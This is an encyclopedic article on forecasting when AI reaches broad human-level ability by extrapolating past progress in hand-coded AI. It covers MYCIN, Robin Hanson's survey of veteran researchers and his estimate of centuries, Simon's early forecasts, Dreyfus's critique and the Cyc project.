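# Past Progress in Hand-Coded AI as a Guide to When Machines Reach Broad Human-Level Ability

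## What hand-coded AI is and how a date is drawn from its progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things that people do by thinking, such as diagnosing an illness, playing chess or holding a conversation. Research under that name began in the 1950s, and for most of the time since then it produced programs whose rules, knowledge and procedures people wrote by hand. Several forecasters have tried to use that record to predict when machines will do about as well as people at most kinds of mental work. They estimate how much of the distance to that goal the research covered in a known number of years, then calculate how long the rest would take at the same pace. Their answers range from a couple of decades to several centuries. The best-known estimate is the economist Robin Hanson's.

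### Hand-written rules and learned behaviour

Hand-coded AI, also called traditional AI, is AI whose behaviour rests on rules, knowledge or procedures that people wrote. A good specimen is MYCIN, a program that a Stanford University team built in the 1970s to advise physicians on treating blood infections and meningitis. MYCIN was an expert system. Such a program has two main parts, according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*: a knowledge base, which is a store of facts and rules about one subject, and an inference engine, which is a general procedure for applying them. Three of MYCIN's rules, put into plain English from the sample session that van Melle printed in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, go roughly like this:

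- If the infection and the organism behind it are known, and the organism points to significant disease, then the organism requires treatment (certainty 1.0).
- If the culture came from a sterile part of the body, and the organism is not a contaminant, then the organism points to significant disease (0.9).
- If the culture is of blood, the organism is gram-positive (it holds a certain dye), and the laboratory added penicillinase (an enzyme that breaks down penicillin), then the organism is a contaminant (0.4).

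The program worked through such rules backwards from a goal. To decide whether an organism required treatment, the inference engine retrieved the rules that end in a conclusion about treatment. The first rule above has a condition about significant disease. If that condition was not yet settled, the program made it a new goal and retrieved the second rule, whose condition about contaminants led to the third. When there were no more rules to apply, the program printed a question for the physician, in this case whether the laboratory had added penicillinase to the culture. The numbers in the rules are certainty factors, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). When a rule's conditions were doubtful, the program took the lowest certainty among them and reduced the certainty of the conclusion accordingly.

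MYCIN's rules were written by hand, without any training. A medical expert stated a piece of knowledge in English and a programmer turned it into code, until the collection reached about 500 rules. It could grow only in this way. The AI pioneer John McCarthy pointed out in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) that medical researchers came to understand the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, so somebody would have had to write the new facts in.

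MYCIN belongs to symbolic AI, the largest branch of hand-coded AI, which represents facts as symbols ("the identity of organism 1 is E. coli") and reasons over them with explicit rules. The branch was so dominant that *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* equated the whole field with "symbolic, nonalgorithmic methods of problem solving". Hand-coded AI also includes some programs outside this branch, such as a traditional chess program, which searches ahead through possible moves and rates each resulting position with a scoring formula that a programmer wrote. The program contains few symbolic facts and almost no chained if-then reasoning, but it counts as hand-coded because people wrote all of it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give this kind of chess program as an example of software that needs no prior learning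 from data.

A learned system gets its behaviour mainly from training on data. The Commission's example is a spam filter. People label a large set of emails as "spam" or "not spam", and a training procedure adjusts the program until it sorts them correctly. The finished filter then sorts unlabelled emails using patterns that nobody wrote down. The best-known learned systems are neural networks, large webs of adjustable numbers loosely modelled on brain cells. People still design the network, gather the data and write the training procedure, but they don't write the knowledge that the system uses.

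By 2012 much of AI fitted neither description. In a probabilistic model of disease, a person decides which variables to include and which of them influence which (smoking affects lung cancer, lung cancer affects coughing), and patient records supply the probabilities. In MYCIN a person would have set those numbers too. In statistical language processing, people similarly chose which properties of a word to count, such as its ending or its neighbours, and a body of text supplied the weights. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, later removed much of that manual choice.

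The mixture matters because some of the evidence on "hand-coded" progress comes from it. Hanson worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993. In his 2012 blog post *AI Progress Estimate*, he recalled that a listener at his 1991 talk on probability had asked how the work could be AI, since it used mathematics. By 2012 the field had completely accepted probability, and the estimate of progress in his post was for the probability-related areas he knew best. That estimate therefore reflects more than the speed of rule-writing.

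### Broad human-level ability

Broad human-level ability means being able to do about as well as people at most kinds of mental task. MYCIN did as well as people at one task, which is a much smaller achievement.

In the late 1970s Yu, Fagan and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, gave ten difficult meningitis cases to the MYCIN program, five specialists on the Stanford faculty and several other prescribers. Eight outside experts then rated every prescription without knowing who had written it or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the five specialists. Ten cases is a small sample, as the investigators acknowledged, but on those cases MYCIN did at least as well as the specialists.

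McCarthy accepted that result and looked at what the program could represent. It could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. If a user entered cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, the program recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy wrote that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before the course ended. A physician supplies the missing knowledge without effort, but the program would lack it however well it prescribed for meningitis.

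Recent definitions of broad human-level ability cover a wide range of mental faculties. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), the common name for this ability, as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It splits the mind into ten components, taken from the theory behind modern intelligence tests, and gives each a tenth of the total score. GPT-5, a learned system from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep hold of new information. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a different list of ten faculties and a comparison with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a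 serious weakness in even one faculty will fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

The two lists differ on physical abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical abilities such as motor skills, while Burnell and colleagues include motor movements among the outputs a system should be able to produce. Robotics is one of the slower fields of AI research, so someone forecasting from the record of that research has to decide whether the forecast date should depend on progress in robotics.

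### The calculation

A fractional progress estimate is a researcher's judgement of what share of the distance to human level a subfield covered in a stated period. (A subfield is a part of AI research, such as computer vision or constraint solving.) One large survey of researchers in 2016 spelled the question out, and AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reproduces the wording in *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*. Call A the state of the subfield when the researcher started work in it, B its state now, and C the state at which software would have roughly human-level ability at the subfield's tasks. The fraction is then

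f = (B − A) / (C − A)

Linear extrapolation assumes that each future year covers as much of the distance as an average past year did. If the subfield covered the fraction f in n years, the whole journey from A to C takes n/f years. Since n of those years have already gone by, the remainder is

n/f − n

With n = 20, the period that Hanson asks about, the results are these:

| Share of the distance covered in 20 years | Whole journey (years) | Years left |
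|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 80 |
| 10% | 200 | 180 |
| 5% | 400 | 380 |
| 1% | 2,000 | 1,980 |

The fraction measures progress from A, so it excludes whatever the subfield could do before the researcher arrived. An answer of "5%" therefore does not mean that machines have 5% of human ability.

The estimated date is also very sensitive to f when f is small. Two researchers who answer 5% and 10% get dates two centuries apart, while the same five-point gap between 20% and 25% moves the date by only twenty years. If a subfield has already reached human level, f is 100% or more, and the formula gives zero or a negative number of years. AI Impacts left such answers out of its calculation from the 2016 survey.

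### What has to be true for the result to be a date

Calculating a date for AI as a whole from a researcher's guess requires four assumptions: that progress is steady, that people can judge the distance to human-level ability, that methods stay comparable, and that some rule can combine many subfields into one date.

The simplest of these assumptions is a steady rate, since dividing n by f treats the past average speed as the future speed. The resulting date will be too late if progress in a subfield keeps speeding up, and too early if it keeps slowing down.

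The distance is harder to estimate than the formula suggests, because it requires knowing where C is. Burnell and colleagues say there is no clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI. In 2012 Hanson admired a system, *Video In Sentences Out* (2012), that wrote short descriptions of simple video clips. He reported that human judges found 26.7% of its sentences true of the clip and 7.9% both true and "salient", or worth saying. These percentages don't measure how far the system was from describing videos as a person would. Even a careful definition can leave the endpoint vague. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the well-educated-adult definition doesn't specify whether a system may wait for a person's prompt before it performs.

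The need for comparable methods is easy to overlook. Hanson asks about each field as people conceived it twenty years earlier, because researchers looking back can always redefine the field around the parts that went well. This keeps the goal fixed, but the method can still change. When researchers in a field switch from writing rules to training networks, the field's past rate of progress reflects a kind of work they no longer do.

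There are also many subfields, each with its own f. Suppose there were only three, with 80, 180 and 380 years to go. Broad ability could arrive with the first, the middle or the last, and the formula doesn't determine which. AI Impacts uses the median and warns that some subfields that matter may not exist yet. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) shows how much such a choice can change the result. It combines the same ten component scores for GPT-5 in several ways. The ordinary average is 58%, a point above the published total. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and so is pulled down more by a weak one, is 16%. The harmonic mean, which is lowered even more by weak scores, is 0%. The geometric mean is above zero only because Fourati replaced the zero for memory storage with a very small number, since the geometric mean of any list containing a zero is zero.

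### Three answers

Taking an outside view means forecasting from the record of similar cases rather than from the details of the case at hand. Hanson calls his calculation an outside view because it uses only the field's past rate of progress, regardless of how promising the latest systems look.

People who reason this way have reached very different estimates. Hanson asked researchers with at least twenty years in their subfields, heard 5–10% most often, and concluded that human-level ability was at least a century away and perhaps many centuries. AI Impacts later used the answers he collected to calculate a median of 372 years from 2020.

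Other estimates are in decades, including those of some early AI researchers and those implied by hopes for Cyc, a long-running project to write everyday knowledge into a computer by hand. Fractional estimates can also be short. AI Impacts derived a median of 36 years, again from 2020, from the 2016 survey, though the respondents were machine-learning researchers, who work on learned systems rather than hand-coded ones.

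Supporters of the remaining position measure progress against growth in computing power rather than years, because computers grew enormously more powerful during the period the researchers were looking back on. They take "twenty years of progress" to stand for a certain multiplication of computing power, so the time to human level depends on how many more such multiplications are needed and how quickly they come.

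## The case for centuries: Robin Hanson's estimate from veteran researchers

Hanson's estimate of centuries began at the 2012 conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). Specialists in probability had founded the conference to have a place to publish when they were outsiders in AI. Hanson presented a paper there on an algorithm for prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. He also listened to the other talks and tried to work out how far the field had come since 1991, when he had given his own talk on probability.

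He guessed that the field had covered 5–10% of the distance to human level in twenty years, at least in the areas related to probability, and he had noticed no acceleration. Over thirty years, he thought, progress could even be said to have slowed, because the big advance he remembered, Judea Pearl's 1988 book, came early in that period. A twenty-year window starting in 1992 leaves out Pearl's book, so the choice of window somewhat affects the fraction. He didn't blame the pace on bad priorities, because he thought even a perfect balance between theory and application would have at most about doubled it.

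A few other people at UAI who had spent twenty years in the field gave Hanson roughly the same figure. He suspected that veterans elsewhere in AI would too, and over the next five years he asked the ones he happened to meet.

### What the veterans answered

Hanson asked Melanie Mitchell at the Singularity Summit, where she spoke, and Aaron Dollar at a private event after Dollar's talk on robotics. Peter Norvig offered his view after coming to one of Hanson's talks. Hanson added each answer to his 2012 blog post, the last in September 2017.

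| Year | Person | Subfield | Share of the distance covered in 20 years | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Robin Hanson | Probability-related areas | 5–10% | None noticed |
| 2012 | A few others at UAI | Not specified | About 5–10% | None noticed |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None noticed |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None noticed |
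| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | No answer recorded |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | No answer recorded |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level 20 years earlier | No answer recorded |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Yes |
| 2014 | Peter Norvig | Speech, translation, search | No figure | No answer recorded |
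| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early vision processing in humans | About 5% | Slowing down |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slowing down |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | No answer recorded |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Only in the last 2–3 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | At human level 20 years earlier, now beyond it | No answer recorded |
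| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | In the last five years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Only in the last five years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations that people can understand | Under 0.5% | No answer recorded |

Fourteen answers remain if we leave out Hanson, the unnamed UAI attendees, and Norvig, who gave no figure. Eight are 5% or 10%, and three are below 1%. The median is 5%.

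The answers on constraint satisfaction don't fit the pattern. Constraint satisfaction means finding values that meet many conditions at once, as in drawing up a school timetable in which no teacher or room has two classes at the same time. A computer can try combinations far faster than a person, and both Faltings and Kautz said that programs had reached human level there two decades before. The median stays at 5% without their answers, but the answers make it harder to know what the respondents meant by human level. Rossi is an expert in constraint reasoning, which is at least a close neighbour, and she thought her field had covered a tenth of the distance and was slowing down. Perhaps she had in mind the whole job, including noticing which conditions matter, while Faltings and Kautz were thinking of solving a problem already written out.

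Language is the other exception. Cardie put the progress at 20%, and Norvig agreed. He told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from not usable to usable in twenty years, though deeper question answering still had far to go. He also agreed with Faltings that some things were already beyond human ability. His example was search, where machines were far better than people at finding relevant facts or pages and fairly good at leaving out irrelevant ones. Two years later, Kautz put the progress in language at 10%.

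The survey was small and informal, as AI Impacts noted in *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014). Hanson questioned fourteen named people and a few unnamed ones in conversation, after meeting them by chance. People who go to the Singularity Summit, or to a talk by Hanson, are not a random sample of AI researchers. Hanson didn't publish the wording he used each time or say whether anyone declined to answer. The answers weren't all independent, since Norvig was agreeing with Cardie and Faltings and so must have known what they had said. Meese studies vision in humans, and his 5% may describe progress in understanding the eye and brain rather than in building machines that see.

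The agreement between people from unrelated fields still gives the estimates some support. Mitchell works on analogies and Legault on robots, and both said 5%. But 5% and 10% are the sort of round numbers people give when they mean "a little". The survey is decent evidence that many veterans in the mid-2010s felt most of the progress towards human-level AI was still to come, but much weaker evidence about how much progress was needed in total.

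### Fields as people defined them twenty years earlier

Hanson's rule that researchers should judge a field as people conceived it twenty years earlier has a large effect on their answers. Suppose that in 1993 a subfield had a hundred open problems, and that by 2013 researchers had solved ten of them. Measured against the 1993 list, the field is 10% done. But researchers tend to write textbooks about the ten problems they solved, find ten related ones that look promising, and gradually stop talking about the other ninety. By 2013 a researcher may think of the field as those twenty problems, half of them solved. That researcher would answer 50% instead of 10%, which cuts the estimated time remaining from 180 years to 20.

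Hanson wanted his survey to avoid this selection bias, in which problems get counted because they went well. He seems to have added the rule to his post only around October 2013, after Mitchell, Shanahan, Hall, Cardie and Faltings had answered, so these five may not have applied it. If they didn't, their answers would, if anything, be too high.

The rule has its own drawback. *AGI Timelines* (2016), a blog post about Hanson's forecast, grants that some changes in how researchers divide up AI are only fads, but argues that others reflect "increased wisdom". AI was immature in the 1990s, so many of its subfields then may have been dead ends. The post's example is genetic algorithms, which improve a program by random variation and selection. By 2016 they looked fairly obsolete beside neural networks. Applied strictly, the rule would count slow progress in genetic algorithms as slow progress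 toward human-level AI, even if human-level AI doesn't require them.

How much this matters depends on whether a subfield is a task or a method. A machine with broad human-level ability presumably has to manage a task like vision by one method or another, but it doesn't need a method that researchers have abandoned. Hanson's list contains both kinds of subfield, and *AGI Timelines* finds fairly similar results for each, which makes the median somewhat more believable.

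### From a fraction to two to four centuries

In 2012 Hanson had loosely concluded a century or more. By 2016 he had narrowed this to an estimate for individual subfields, half of which would take two to four centuries to reach human level at past rates. That range is the total time implied by answers of 10% and 5% progress over twenty years. It includes those twenty years, but they hardly matter when the percentages are so rough. He expected broad ability to take longer still, because the slower half of the subfields would remain below human level at that point.

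The estimate became important because of Hanson's (2016) book *The Age of Em*, which is about a future economy of brain emulations, or ems, rather than hand-coded AI. An em is a computer model of one particular human brain, made by scanning the brain and running a model with the same connections on a fast computer. It would have the habits and skills of the person scanned. An employer could train one em for a job and then copy it a million times. Hanson expected cheap ems within perhaps a century, and thought that they would then displace humans in most jobs and that the world economy might double in size every few weeks.

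None of this would happen if "usual AI", Hanson's name for the hand-coded kind, reached human level before ems arrived, because employers would have little reason to copy human minds once ordinary software could do the work. Hanson uses the veterans' answers as evidence that usual AI is progressing slowly. In *The Age of Em* he assumes that when ems arrive, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human level, which leaves a substantial period of high demand for em labour. His argument depends more on ems arriving first than on when they arrive, so the premise would hold even if ems took many centuries, as long as usual AI took longer.

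The survey's median answer supports the claim of "less than halfway", but the upper end of Hanson's range does not, unless the slower subfields hold back the whole field. If ems arrive a century from now, a typical subfield will have had six twenty-year periods, counting the one the veterans were looking back on. At the median of 5% per period, it will have covered 30% of the distance. At 10%, it will have covered 60%.

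However, ems wouldn't go centuries of calendar time without competition from usual AI. Hanson expected an economy that doubles so quickly to speed up all research, including research on usual AI, and he estimated that the whole em era would last about a year or two. It would feel far longer to most ems, because they would run much faster than human brains.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander liked the book, but in his *Book Review* (2016) he complained that Hanson set aside published surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, who generally expected human-level AI in less than fifty years, in favour of informal conversations. Hanson was much less demanding about brain emulation. As far as Alexander could tell, Hanson had not asked a single neuroscientist when scanning and simulation would be ready, and had relied on a few hopeful articles by enthusiasts. This is a serious objection to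 Hanson's view that emulation will arrive first. If veterans' views of the obstacles are the best guide to the speed of AI, they ought to be the best guide to the speed of brain scanning too. Alexander added that engineers usually build a thing before they understand its biological counterpart, as when they powered cars with combustion engines rather than artificial muscles.

Alexander also doubted that the rate of progress would stay steady, because a larger economy, better supporting technology and more research money should make the next twenty years more productive than the last twenty. Hanson replied in the book that extra research funding usually brings much less than a proportionate increase in progress, citing Alston and colleagues (2011). Alexander found that this paper was about government spending on agricultural research and crop productivity. In Hanson's defence, *AGI Timelines*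 notes that he elsewhere cites Ulku (2004), which covers research spending of all kinds in thirty countries. Neither paper is about AI. Even if each extra dollar buys less progress than the one before, total progress still speeds up when funding grows fast enough.

*AGI Timelines* concludes that there is a 15% chance Hanson is basically right about when other kinds of AI will arrive, given his assumptions about ems. It recommends considering both the large survey and the outside view, because the forecasting experts Philip Tetlock and Nate Silver do not support relying on either alone.

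### Why ask about the last twenty years?

Hanson accepts that AI researchers tend to say forty or fifty years when asked directly for a date. His own timelines are longer, and Bergal (2019), who interviewed him with Robert Long for AI Impacts, thought this explained much of his disagreement with people who want AI risk to get more attention. In that interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he defended his way of questioning researchers.

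His main reason is that veterans know what remains unsolved. Somebody who has worked on hard problems for twenty years has seen many techniques tried and knows what none of them could do. A newcomer lacks this knowledge and is more easily carried away by a success. Hanson recalled that people in the 1960s expected a machine that could play chess to be able to do anything, since chess seemed to require being smart. He thought that many people were making the same mistake about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. An experienced researcher would admire AlphaGo and then list what made its task easier. In Go, unlike in most of life, the rules never change, both players can see the whole board, and every game has a clear result.

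He also thinks that people answer concrete questions more soberly than abstract ones. According to construal-level theory in psychology, people thinking about something broad and distant rely confidently on simple theories and neglect messy details, but they see the difficulties when they think about something particular and close. Hanson gave the example of marriage. People asked whether they will have a happy marriage say "sure", but if they are asked whether their present relationship will get through next week, they begin to think of everything they still have to work out. Asking when AI will reach human level is a question of the distant sort, while asking researchers how far they have got in the past twenty years on the problems they work on is a question about their own working lives.

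Hanson mentioned a survey as evidence that the abstract answers are unreliable. It had asked when computers would be able to do nearly everything and when most people would lose their jobs, and the second date was about twice as far away. The answers looked inconsistent to Hanson, since employers would surely use computers that did everything more cheaply. If they are inconsistent, at least one of them is wrong, but that doesn't show that the earlier date is wrong or that the right answer is centuries away.

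The argument from concreteness has a further difficulty. A veteran remembers the last twenty years in detail, but to say "5%" the veteran also has to imagine human-level ability, which is the kind of broad, distant thinking that Hanson distrusts. Knowing the obstacles could also mislead. Someone who has watched many problems resist separate attempts will tend to expect to solve them one by one, and will give little weight to a new method that solves many at once.

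Hanson said that his estimate doesn't directly settle the chance of human-level AI arriving surprisingly early. If the average expected wait is two hundred years and AI is equally likely to arrive in any year, the chance of it arriving next year is half a percent, which he thought high enough to justify preparing now. He thought the real chance was lower, because he believes that innovation consists mostly of many small steps. If so, a field that is visibly no more than halfway would have to take nearly all of the remaining steps in a few years, which is very unlikely.

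### Earlier booms, and one researcher they fooled

When Hanson gave the interview, many people took AlphaGo and similar programs as a sign that AI had entered a new period. He was unimpressed because he had seen such excitement before. By his count, interest in AI had also boomed in the 1930s, the 1960s and 1970s, and the 1990s, and each time people pointed mainly to demonstrations of machines doing things no machine could do before. Those demonstrations were impressive relative to what people were used to, but human-level AI didn't follow.

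In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson recalls reading about dramatic new AI programs in 1983, when he was a 25-year-old graduate student in physics. He concluded that AI must be close to exceeding people at most kinds of thinking, so he left his studies and went to Silicon Valley to work on it. "Needless to say, I was quite wrong", he writes, adding that such demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950. He learned that people are bad at judging how far AI is from human ability. Our own minds feel simple to us because introspection hides most of their complexity.

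This is a good argument against treating a demonstration as proof that human-level AI is near, but it can't establish that such AI is far off. If human-level AI does arrive, a last boom will come before it, and during that boom someone could correctly say that all the earlier ones had failed to produce it. It would help to measure whether the latest advances are larger than those of earlier booms. Hanson agreed and asked for better data of that kind. Without it, he thought the sensible default was that AlphaGo was a large advance, but no larger than others in the previous seventy years of computing.

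### The condition of a similar regime

Hanson's forecast assumes that researchers will remain in a similar regime, with similar problems, tools, people and incentives. "If the regime would change, then past experience is not relevant," he told AI Impacts in 2019. He believed that the regime was still similar.

Some of Hanson's own respondents gave him reason to wonder whether progress was speeding up. Before mid-2015, only Dollar had noticed any acceleration. Then Kelley, Kautz and Legault all reported it within about a year of one another, and each said it had begun in the previous two to five years. That places the change in the early 2010s, when deep learning was spreading across subfields. Three people are too few to prove anything, and Husfeldt's answer of less than 0.5% came after theirs. But they were the kind of witnesses Hanson recommends, and they were describing their own fields.

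An average over twenty years almost hides such a change. If a subfield covered 2% of the distance in fifteen years and another 3% in the next five, its veteran would truthfully answer "5%", and the formula would give 380 more years. At the pace of the last five years alone, the rest would take about 160 years, or less if the pace kept rising. Hanson did ask about acceleration and recorded the answers, but he didn't use them in his estimate of two to four centuries.

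Hanson kept to a long forecast even after learned systems such as the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news. In a statement from that time, he gave roughly 2150 as his median date for human-level AI. He was "pretty sure" that it wouldn't come within thirty years and offered to bet on it. He still thought emulations slightly more likely to get there first than AI built on language models. His date is earlier than two to four centuries would suggest, and he supported it with different evidence, based on how much the world economy pays for the contributions of people, machines, computers and AI. People earned far more than machines, machines far more than computers, and computers far more than AI, whose share had long been very low and was rising very slowly. He would start to worry about AI displacing humans once that share became high. Payments are hard to dispute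 and don't depend on anyone's reaction to a demonstration. They may also lag behind ability, since a firm needs time to reorganise its work around a new tool, and a capable program that costs next to nothing adds very little to the total.

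## The case for decades: early AI forecasts and the Cyc project

People have also concluded from the progress of hand-coded AI that human-level ability was a few decades away, and many of them had written the programs themselves. The early forecasters reasoned from how quickly machines had begun to do things that used to take a mind. Later, the Cyc project tried to be more exact by estimating how many things a person knows and how long a team would need to write them down. Hanson's veterans, by contrast, estimated what share of the distance to human-level ability the field had covered.

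### Simon's ten-year forecasts

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, gave a talk in which he said that machines could already think, learn and create. "In a visible future", he went on, they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He added four predictions, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reprinted eight years later. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, gives them roughly as follows. Within ten years:

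- a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about what programs are like.

Simon had only a few programs to go on. With Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw, he had written the Logic Theorist, which used trial and error guided by rules of thumb to prove 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a founding work of modern logic. A chess program at Los Alamos had beaten a weak player on a reduced board, and another, for an IBM computer, had played two "passable amateur games". In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon announced their own chess program. They wrote that getting a machine to prove an important theorem or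 compose good music would take "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs.

Later forecasts were broader. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1985, when Simon's twenty years ended, the best hand-coded programs were expert systems that each did one narrow job. Machines still lacked broad ability in the 1990s, a generation after Minsky's forecast.

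The ten-year forecasts had failed by 1967. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960, and no computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997. The forecast about a mathematical theorem also failed. Supporters praised a program by Herbert Gelernter for finding a proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. One reviewer wrote that the greatest mathematicians had missed this proof for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced it to Pappus, who lived around 300 AD. In 1960 Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but machines were not doing so by 1963.

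Machine translation shows how sensible people came to make such forecasts. The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel recalled that researchers solved a large number of problems in the first year or so and felt that a working system was close. But they had solved the easiest problems, and the "few" that remained were very hard. Someone who had solved ninety of a hundred listed problems would seem to be 90% done, yet the last ten could take longer than the first ninety. By 1964 American government agencies had spent about $16 million on the work, and the main result was a better understanding of how complicated language is.

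### Dreyfus and the man in the tree

The RAND Corporation, the research organisation where Newell and Simon did much of this work, asked Dreyfus to evaluate it. According to Brey (2001), he got the job through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there. Dreyfus thought the early successes and the later disappointments had the same cause. The programs did well at tasks they could do by working through definite possibilities one at a time, but people do something else as well.

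Dreyfus's main example was a chess player thinking aloud while choosing a move. The player began, "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", and only then worked out particular moves and replies. A program could imitate the second part, but it had no way of noticing that one corner of the board looked promising, so it had to examine possibilities that multiplied with every move ahead. Dreyfus believed the player was using information at the edge of attention, and he called this "fringe consciousness". He thought people also tell the essential parts of a problem from the accidental ones, and can leave a meaning vague until they need it to be precise. All three abilities seemed to him beyond any program for a digital computer.

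If Dreyfus was right, measuring progress toward human ability was a mistake. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, the editors of a well-known collection of AI papers, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon.

A man climbing a tree gets closer to the moon with each metre, but he can't reach it because the tree ends. If he climbs ten metres in a minute, linear extrapolation would still predict that he covers the 384,000 kilometres to the moon in about 73 years. The objection therefore applies as much to Hanson's forecast of centuries as to Simon's forecast of decades. If rule-writing can't reach human-level ability at all, we can't use its past speed to predict when machines will get there.

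Dreyfus sorted mental tasks into four groups and forecast how digital computers would do in each. That makes it possible to check him.

| Dreyfus's group | Examples | His forecast in 1965 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative | Word-by-word translation | Programmable | Hand-coded programs did it |
| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, draughts, reading a typed page | Programmable | Hand-coded programs did it |
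| Complex formal | Chess, Go | Little progress | Hand-coded search won at chess, learned systems at Go |
| Non-formal | Understanding ordinary language, recognising distorted patterns | Out of reach | Learned systems made most of the progress |

The last row mostly supports Dreyfus. In the 1960s, programmers usually chose the features that a pattern-recognition program looked for, such as the strokes of a letter. Dreyfus quoted a survey by Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, who wrote that no program could yet generate such features for itself. He thought even this too hopeful, because it treated that inability as the main obstacle. One recent program could already generate some of its own features, yet machines still recognised patterns by rigidly working through possibilities. Selfridge and Neisser were closer to right about the main obstacle, since the breakthrough in vision and language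 came when deep-learning networks learned their own features from data. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, revisits the four research areas that Dreyfus had called stagnant and finds that neural systems outperform people in game playing, translation and pattern recognition, but not in problem solving. GPT-5's full marks in mathematics in 2025 suggest that the gap in problem solving has since narrowed.

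Dreyfus also said that success with non-formal tasks would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only known example. This was wrong, because neural networks run on digital computers. But he also quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who hoped for a machine whose individual components would not carry out simple, easily described functions. This fairly describes a neural network, even one simulated on an ordinary computer.

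Chess is the clearest evidence against him. He suspected that a program made of hand-written scoring rules would run into fundamental limits, since what counts as danger to a piece depends on the whole position. But programs with crude scoring rules became champions by searching far more positions than a person could, without needing a human player's sense of which part of the board looked promising. So a method can look hopeless for thirty years and still eventually succeed, at least where the rules are fixed.

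AI researchers reacted badly to the comparison with alchemy. Brey reports that Newell and Simon attacked the paper vigorously. Papert's draft reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, has a chapter headed "Liars?" on the charge that Simon had hidden his program's difficulties.

### Cyc and the facts that nobody writes down

Unlike Simon, Douglas Lenat said what quantity he was extrapolating. He began Cyc in 1984 and published estimates of how much everyday knowledge his team would have to enter by hand, what that would cost and when they would finish.

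The unit of entry in Cyc is the assertion, a single statement in a logical language that a program can reason with. Slightly simplified, two assertions look like this:

`(isa Socrates Human)`

`(implies (isa ?X Human) (Mortal ?X))`

The first means that Socrates is a human. The second is a rule that for any X, if X is a human, then X is mortal. An inference engine can substitute Socrates for X and conclude `(Mortal Socrates)`, which nobody entered.

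Lenat wanted such statements for everything that people assume without saying. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) gives the example "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Anyone who understands the two sentences can tell, without being told, that Wellington outlived Napoleon. The reader has to know that news of a death can sadden people, that they must have heard the news first, and that the dead don't hear news. No encyclopedia prints these facts, because its writers assume that every reader already knows them.

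Lenat's team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence and wrote down what each author had left out. For example, if a factory uses up coke (a fuel made from coal) to turn ore into metal, the coke and the ore must each be worth less than the metal. The team would enter that, then the more general rule that commercial products are worth more than the materials that go into them.

### Why a hand-written start was supposed to lead to learning

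Lenat and Feigenbaum had two reasons for expecting so much from a large stock of facts. One was the success of expert systems. Feigenbaum had helped to build Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For one compound with 20 carbon atoms, geometry alone allowed nearly 43 million arrangements. Adding rules about chemical bonds and two kinds of laboratory measurement left a single candidate. The program needed hardly any clever searching because this knowledge had ruled out almost all the possibilities.

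But expert systems failed badly outside their subjects. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* describes a hypothetical skin-disease program that examines a ten-year-old car with reddish spots and diagnoses measles. A person facing an unfamiliar problem falls back on general knowledge or compares it with something familiar. Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that programs needed to be able to do the same.

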